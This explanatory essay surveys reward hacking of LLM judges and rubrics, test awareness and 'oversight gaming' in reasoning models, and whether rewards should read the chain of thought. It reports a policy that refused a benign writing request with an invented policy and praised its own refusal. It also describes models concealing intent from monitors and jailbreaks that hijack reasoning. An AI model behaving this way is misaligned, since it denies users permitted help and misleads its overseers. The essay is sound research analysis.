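In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader that reasons before it scores is harder to fool on general user requests. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 scores. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used each judge as the reward in GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

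All the policies trained against judges that didn't reason ended in ordinary reward hacking. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each request, written by the reference judge, raised its agreement with the reference judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still exploited it.

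When trained with reasoning judges, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse requests, yet the reference judge's scores rose along with the training judge's. Asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the model replied that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the response had ended, praised its own refusal as correct, and made up a policy forbidding exactly this request. The researchers inspected roughly 100 of its answers and found the same pattern in all of them.

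The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, this small model scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers used similar tricks and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times to add warnings about the pattern, but the warnings did not help.

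Reasoning made the judges harder to fool in simple ways, but only if they had learned from the reference judge's own reasoning. Judges that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone led to ordinary hacking, as did judges that wrote only about 40 tokens before scoring, though to a lesser degree. The most likely explanation is that a judge trained to imitate another's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so whatever fools the copy fools the original. Agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers would not have predicted any of this. The reasoning judge behind the Llama result agreed with the reference judge slightly less often than the best judge without reasoning.

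This is a particular concern for safety training because the model exploited the judge's tendency to reward appeals to rules. Refusing and citing a policy is often the right response, and a judge without the real policy can't tell when the citation is false. OpenAI's deliberative alignment gives its judge the actual specification, which should make an invented rule easier to catch, but Liu and colleagues did not test a judge of that kind.

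### Changing the rubric during training

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes rubric hacking as overfitting, meaning that the policy adapts too closely to one fixed list of criteria. An obvious remedy is to vary the list. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All answers to the same prompt in that step faced the same shortened rubric, so their scores remained comparable:

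reward = Σ mₖ wₖ sₖ / Σ mₖ wₖ

For criterion k, mₖ is 1 if the criterion is included and 0 if it is not, wₖ is its weight, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it. An opening summary that satisfies "well organised" is now rewarded only in steps that include that criterion, while a broadly better answer scores well under almost any selection of criteria.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, judged the policy on questions from other datasets. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

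| Criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout raised the late scores by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science while barely reducing the reward on the training questions. It slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Ending the ordinary science run at its peak, around step 200, would have given a much higher score (67.5) than the late average with dropout (57.4). Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't afford a judge good enough to find the peak.

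Yang and colleagues also found that near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raises this to 50%, and it gave better results in both subjects and at every model size. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than leaving out none. An existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ most did worse still, with a late medical score of 27.0.

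Varying which rubric criteria are scored at each training step would need an exception for safety. If the criterion against disallowed content is left out, an answer that gives operational instructions for causing harm can earn full marks at that step. The average over many steps would still favour safe answers, but there is no good reason to reward dangerous ones even occasionally. A developer could keep the critical criteria in every step and vary only those about style and helpfulness.

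### Attacking the rubric before training

Another remedy is to find the gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack and repair each rubric for up to seven rounds. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then rewrites the criteria, and the change is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves. For example, if a car-theft rubric forbids "numbered instructions", the attacker might write the same instructions as a paragraph. A good repair would forbid any detail that lets a reader carry out the theft.

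The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt. Only one of the nine test sets measured safety, and accuracy there rose from 89.9% with the single-attempt rubrics to 91.6% with the repaired ones. Average accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

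The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 general requests, and RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. This is weak evidence against hacking because GPT-4.1 judged all the benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues had shown that a small policy can fool it. RubricArmor kept its lead when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting, so its advantage doesn't come only from longer answers.

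### Better graders and a time to stop

Of these remedies, replacing a weak grader with a stronger one had the largest measured effect. In the medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, it cut the exploitation rate at the end of training from 65% to about 20% and roughly halved the drop in overall quality, as rated by judges without rubrics. It is also the only remedy with direct evidence from safety training, where larger graders reduced over-refusal in OpenAI's 2024 experiments. But a stronger grader doesn't fix a rubric that is missing a criterion.

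Developers can use a held-out judge, which scores the model being trained but never supplies its reward, to decide when to stop training. DeepSeek handled the same problem more crudely, by limiting preference-based rewards to R1's last 400 training steps. A held-out judge helps only if it misses different failures than the training grader does. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 both accepted the invented policy, which a person reading a few of those answers would have noticed at once.

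Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without using an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and compared the log probability of each answer with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising almost to the end of training. A developer could try the same measurement with a safety specification in the prompt.

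Researchers can also use training logs to find when hacking begins. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the shortcut and searches for the step where hacking began. Its estimates for the six runs with hacking were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them from the slow-spreading format bias. Simpler monitors that judged one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

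OpenAI corrects for padding when it evaluates models on HealthBench, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In the professional version of the test, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 and that of GPT-5.5, whose answers were longer, from 57.2 to 51.8. OpenAI does not describe applying this correction to its training rewards.

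### Models that reason about their graders

The policies in these experiments found their graders' weaknesses by trial and error. A model that thinks about how it will be scored might find them faster. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for chain-of-thought reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI uses another model to search for it. Such reasoning became slightly more common during Astra's training, by an amount that varied between datasets, as it had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

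A model can think about its grader without exploiting it. On a set of extremely hard hacking tasks, much of Astra's metagaming seems to have been about whether the task was impossible on purpose, which is a reasonable question. OpenAI uses a separate term, "oversight gaming", for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was supposed to show. The monitor has to infer oversight gaming from the chain of thought and can't establish what caused the behaviour.

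OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both models. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness still could.

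Apollo Research found more test awareness when it tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning setting, the model's written output showed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. All these figures count only awareness that the model writes down, and OpenAI warns that reasoning about oversight may not remain visible in the chain of thought.

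## Whether the grader should read the model's reasoning

OpenAI's monitor, which looks for reasoning about graders, is useful only while the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing. A safety reward can make the chain of thought less faithful, depending on whether the grader reads it or only the answer. Developers of reasoning models have to choose between the two, a choice that didn't arise with chat models that answered immediately.

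Training changes the model's reasoning even when the grader is given only the answer. GRPO gives the reasoning and the answer the same advantage, so a high-scoring answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The developer is therefore deciding only whether the wording of the reasoning can directly affect the score.

### DeepSeek's choice and OpenAI's

DeepSeek had R1's safety model score the reasoning along with the answer in order to catch harmful content anywhere in the process. Its helpfulness model read only the answer because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. DeepSeek accepted that interference on safety prompts. A single score also doesn't show whether the reasoning or the answer lowered it. If the policy lists a thief's tools in its reasoning and then writes the careful overview (answer B), the overview loses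 reward because of a list it doesn't contain.

OpenAI does not base the reward on the model's reasoning in the safe-completion training of Yuan and colleagues. Halstead and Westover note in an essay on deliberative alignment that the same is true of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o-series models.

OpenAI still trains the reasoning in its supervised stage, where the model learns to imitate reasoning that cites the specification. OpenAI describes the whole method as a mix of process-based and outcome-based supervision. Imitation has a fixed target, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever wording scores well, including wording that nobody would have chosen as an example.

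### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

The main argument for reading the reasoning is that it can contain harmful material even when the answer is a refusal. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou et al., 2026) measured how often this happens in 15 reasoning models, giving each 41,000 prompts drawn from collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and real chats. Two judge models scored the reasoning and the answer separately on 20 safety principles, from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation). Reasoning or an answer counted as unsafe if the judges' average score reached 4 on any principle.

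A "leak" is unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer. When a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to poison someone's food, its reasoning covered types of poison, dosage and ways to avoid detection, but the model then refused and recommended calling the emergency services. An "escape" is an unsafe answer after reasoning that looks harmless. When asked for recipes that could exist in a video game, the same model reasoned about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real weapons.

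| Model | Leaks, share of prompts | Escapes, share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05% | 0.63% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57% | 1.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84% | 0.79% |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49% | 0.20% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Leaks occurred on fewer than 1% of prompts for 13 of the 15 models. R1's 0.06% is about 25 prompts out of 41,000. At rates this low, judging errors could account for many of the leaks, and the human check of the judges covered only 80 samples. Some leaks are also artifacts of the cut-off, since reasoning that scores 4 followed by an answer that scores 3.5 counts as a leak. R1's low rate can't be attributed to its safety reward, because the study did not compare models trained with and without a reward on the reasoning.

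Most unsafe reasoning seems to end in an unsafe answer, at least in weak models. On a separate set of 2,000 similar prompts, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation wrote unsafe reasoning for 354. At its leak rate of 0.84%, about 17 of those would have ended in a safe answer. A grader that reads only answers would therefore penalise roughly 95% of the unsafe reasoning. In six of the 15 models, escapes were more common than leaks, and a grader can catch escapes only by reading the answer.

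### Who can read it

How much a leak matters depends on who sees the reasoning. If the user can read a discussion of poisons and dosages, refusing afterwards doesn't protect anyone. If the user sees only the answer, the discussion does little direct harm and may help the developer recognize that the request was dangerous. But Li and colleagues point out that reasoning can also end up in logs or pass to external tools, so a developer can't assume it will stay hidden.

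A company that runs its own service can filter the reasoning or show a summary without changing the reward. Li and colleagues tested another alternative, which shifts the model's internal activations away from patterns associated with unsafe text while it answers. In the 7-billion-parameter distillation, this cut unsafe reasoning on the 2,000 prompts by 44%, and the model kept 97.7% of its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. They did not test whether the altered reasoning was still a good guide to the model's behaviour.

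Anyone who can download a model's weights can remove any of these protections, but the effects of training are harder to remove. The case for scoring the reasoning is therefore much stronger for an open model like R1 than for o3 or GPT-5.

### What a reward can do to the reasoning

The objection to letting the grader read the reasoning is that the model can learn to omit incriminating sentences and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), adding a monitor's score to the reward made the reasoning less informative in all three settings tested, but in two of them it also became less informative with the task reward alone.

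Hiding the reasoning from the grader therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. But scoring it could have a serious downside, because developers use the same text to look for problems that no safety rubric covers. If safety training had taught o1-preview to write more presentable reasoning, OpenAI's monitor might have found fewer invented policies even though the model was inventing just as many.

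Halstead and Westover warn that a grader that can't see the reasoning can't always tell when an answer misdescribes how the model reached it, so a model that sometimes lies about its process can earn more reward than one that never does. In the overview of car theft, for example, the model might claim to have carefully compared police statistics when it hadn't. This is a weakness of OpenAI's design, but a grader with a record of the model's searches and tool calls could catch many such claims without scoring the reasoning.

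### A reward for recognising harm early

Several of the rewards tested on small open models cover the reasoning, including Alibaba's and SAVeR². One of the most explicit is SARA, from Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. On harmful prompts its reward is

R = ½ · R_cot · R_SA + ½ · R_ans

R_cot and R_ans are a safety classifier's scores for the reasoning and the answer, each from 0 to 1. R_SA is the bonus for recognising harm early. A judge model goes through the reasoning sentence by sentence to find the first that identifies the request as harmful and gives this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. If k of the N sentences come before it, R_SA = 1 − k/N. If there is no such sentence, R_SA is 0. On benign prompts, the reward depends only on how fully the final answer avoids refusing.

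Suppose the car-theft question is in the harmful set and each chain of thought has 20 sentences. With illustrative classifier scores, the rewards are:

| Chain of thought | Answer | R_cot | R_SA | R_ans | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the request harmful in sentence 1 and limits the answer | B, overview | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Does the same in sentence 11 | B, overview | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
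| Concludes that general information is acceptable | B, overview | 0.8 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Calls the request harmful in sentence 1 | A, operational steps | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The first three answers are identical. Only the third chain of thought fits a specification that permits general information, but its reward is below the group mean of 0.615, so training makes it less likely. The policy gets a higher reward by opening with a statement that the request is harmful, even if nothing in the prompt supports it. Because the two halves of the reward are added, operational steps after such an opening get nearly as much reward as a good overview without one.

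Zhou and colleagues trained two DeepSeek distillations, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts. In half of the training examples, the chain of thought started with prewritten misleading text that the model had to overcome. This prepares the model for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of its reasoning. The comparison method, RECAP, used the same prompts but rewarded only the answer.

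The table gives the smaller model's results as percentages. "Recognition" is the share of chains of thought with at least one sentence of the rewarded kind, and "agreement" is the share of outputs whose reasoning and answer are either both safe or both unsafe. The attack results come from StrongREJECT, and the others come from SafeChain, a set of harmful requests.

| Reward | Recognition, prefilling | Safe answers, prefilling | Agreement, prefilling | Recognition, no attack | Safe answers, no attack |
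|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 56.6 | 79.8 |
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| R_cot only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 97.4 |
| R_SA only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 | 71.4 | 87.4 |
| SARA, all three | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 72.8 | 95.4 |

SARA raised recognition under attack by 17 points over the answer-only reward. It also raised the rate of unsafe answers about fourfold, from 0.6% to 2.6% under attack and from 1.2% to 4.6% without one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which is a bad one for a developer whose users never see the reasoning.

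Recognition improved less on the larger model, from 70.9% to 77.0% under attack. Against H-CoT, a jailbreak that hijacks the reasoning, SARA was hardly better than the answer-only reward. On the smaller model, 52% of answers were safe with SARA and 50% with the answer-only reward, and on the larger model 56% were safe with both. Over-refusal was lower than with RECAP on the smaller model and changed little on the larger one.

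### Whether the tests could detect disguised reasoning

Zhou and colleagues call any mismatch between reasoning and answer "deceptive", but that is a strong word for a model that openly considers a harmful plan and then refuses. I would be more worried by a model that routinely writes the approved sentence while something else determines its answer. It would score very well on recognition, and also on agreement if its answers were safe.

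The judge that awarded R_SA in training also measured recognition afterwards. To check for bias, the researchers repeated the measurement with two other judges, and SARA led by 15 and 18 points under attack. The sentences are therefore present, and SARA did not merely exploit a quirk of one judge. But all three judges read the same visible text, so their measurements can't show whether a sentence influenced the answer.

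A higher rate of recognising harm is poor evidence that a model behaves more safely. Without an attack, the model trained with R_SA alone recognised harm about as often as the one trained on answers alone (71.4% against 71.0%), but gave ten times as many unsafe answers.

Agreement has a different flaw. A chain of thought counts as safe if the model recognises the harm and turns away from it in even one sentence, whatever else the chain contains. The poisoning example would probably pass, even though a user could read the discussion of dosages. SARA's R_cot penalises such text during training, but the headline test can miss it.

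A better test would delete the sentence in which the model recognizes a harmful request, or replace it with a neutral one, and check whether this ever affects the model's decision to refuse. Researchers could also give the model tasks it can cheat on, and compare how often a monitor catches the cheating before and after safety training. Zhou and colleagues examined the internal representations of three models as released, and found that those of harmful and harmless prompts differed more just before the answer than just before the reasoning. They attribute this to rewards that cover only answers, but they did not compare models trained with different rewards or report the same measurement after SARA.

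*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025) measured conduct more directly. It trained models to flag misaligned strategies in their own reasoning and used the flag as an extra reward. Deceptive behaviour fell by 43.8% on average. This measure is more relevant than a count of approved sentences, but whether a monitor can read the trained model's intentions would still need to be tested separately.

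### Practice in 2026

In its 2026 disclosures, Anthropic treats exposing the reasoning to the reward as a fault to be fixed. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts these incidents and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the earlier one.

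The problem continued in later models. Anthropic estimated in its next risk report, from August, that reasoning had leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a news item carried by the broker Webull. Anthropic aims to bring this below 0.1% with new controls. The percentages don't measure the resulting harm, which also depends on how the reward treated the reasoning. Leakage in 2.7% of episodes might do some harm if the reward consistently favoured reassuring text, whereas even 8% would do little if the reward happened to ignore the reasoning.

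OpenAI also values readable reasoning as a way to monitor its models. In research from 2026, it tested whether models can reshape their chains of thought when told to, and found that they are generally bad at it. Longer thinking and more reinforcement learning made them worse. In one small model trained on mathematics, the ability fell more than tenfold. This is reassuring about a model that tries to disguise its reasoning during a test, but less reassuring about a model whose reasoning was graded during training, because thousands of training updates can build in a habit that the model could not adopt on request.
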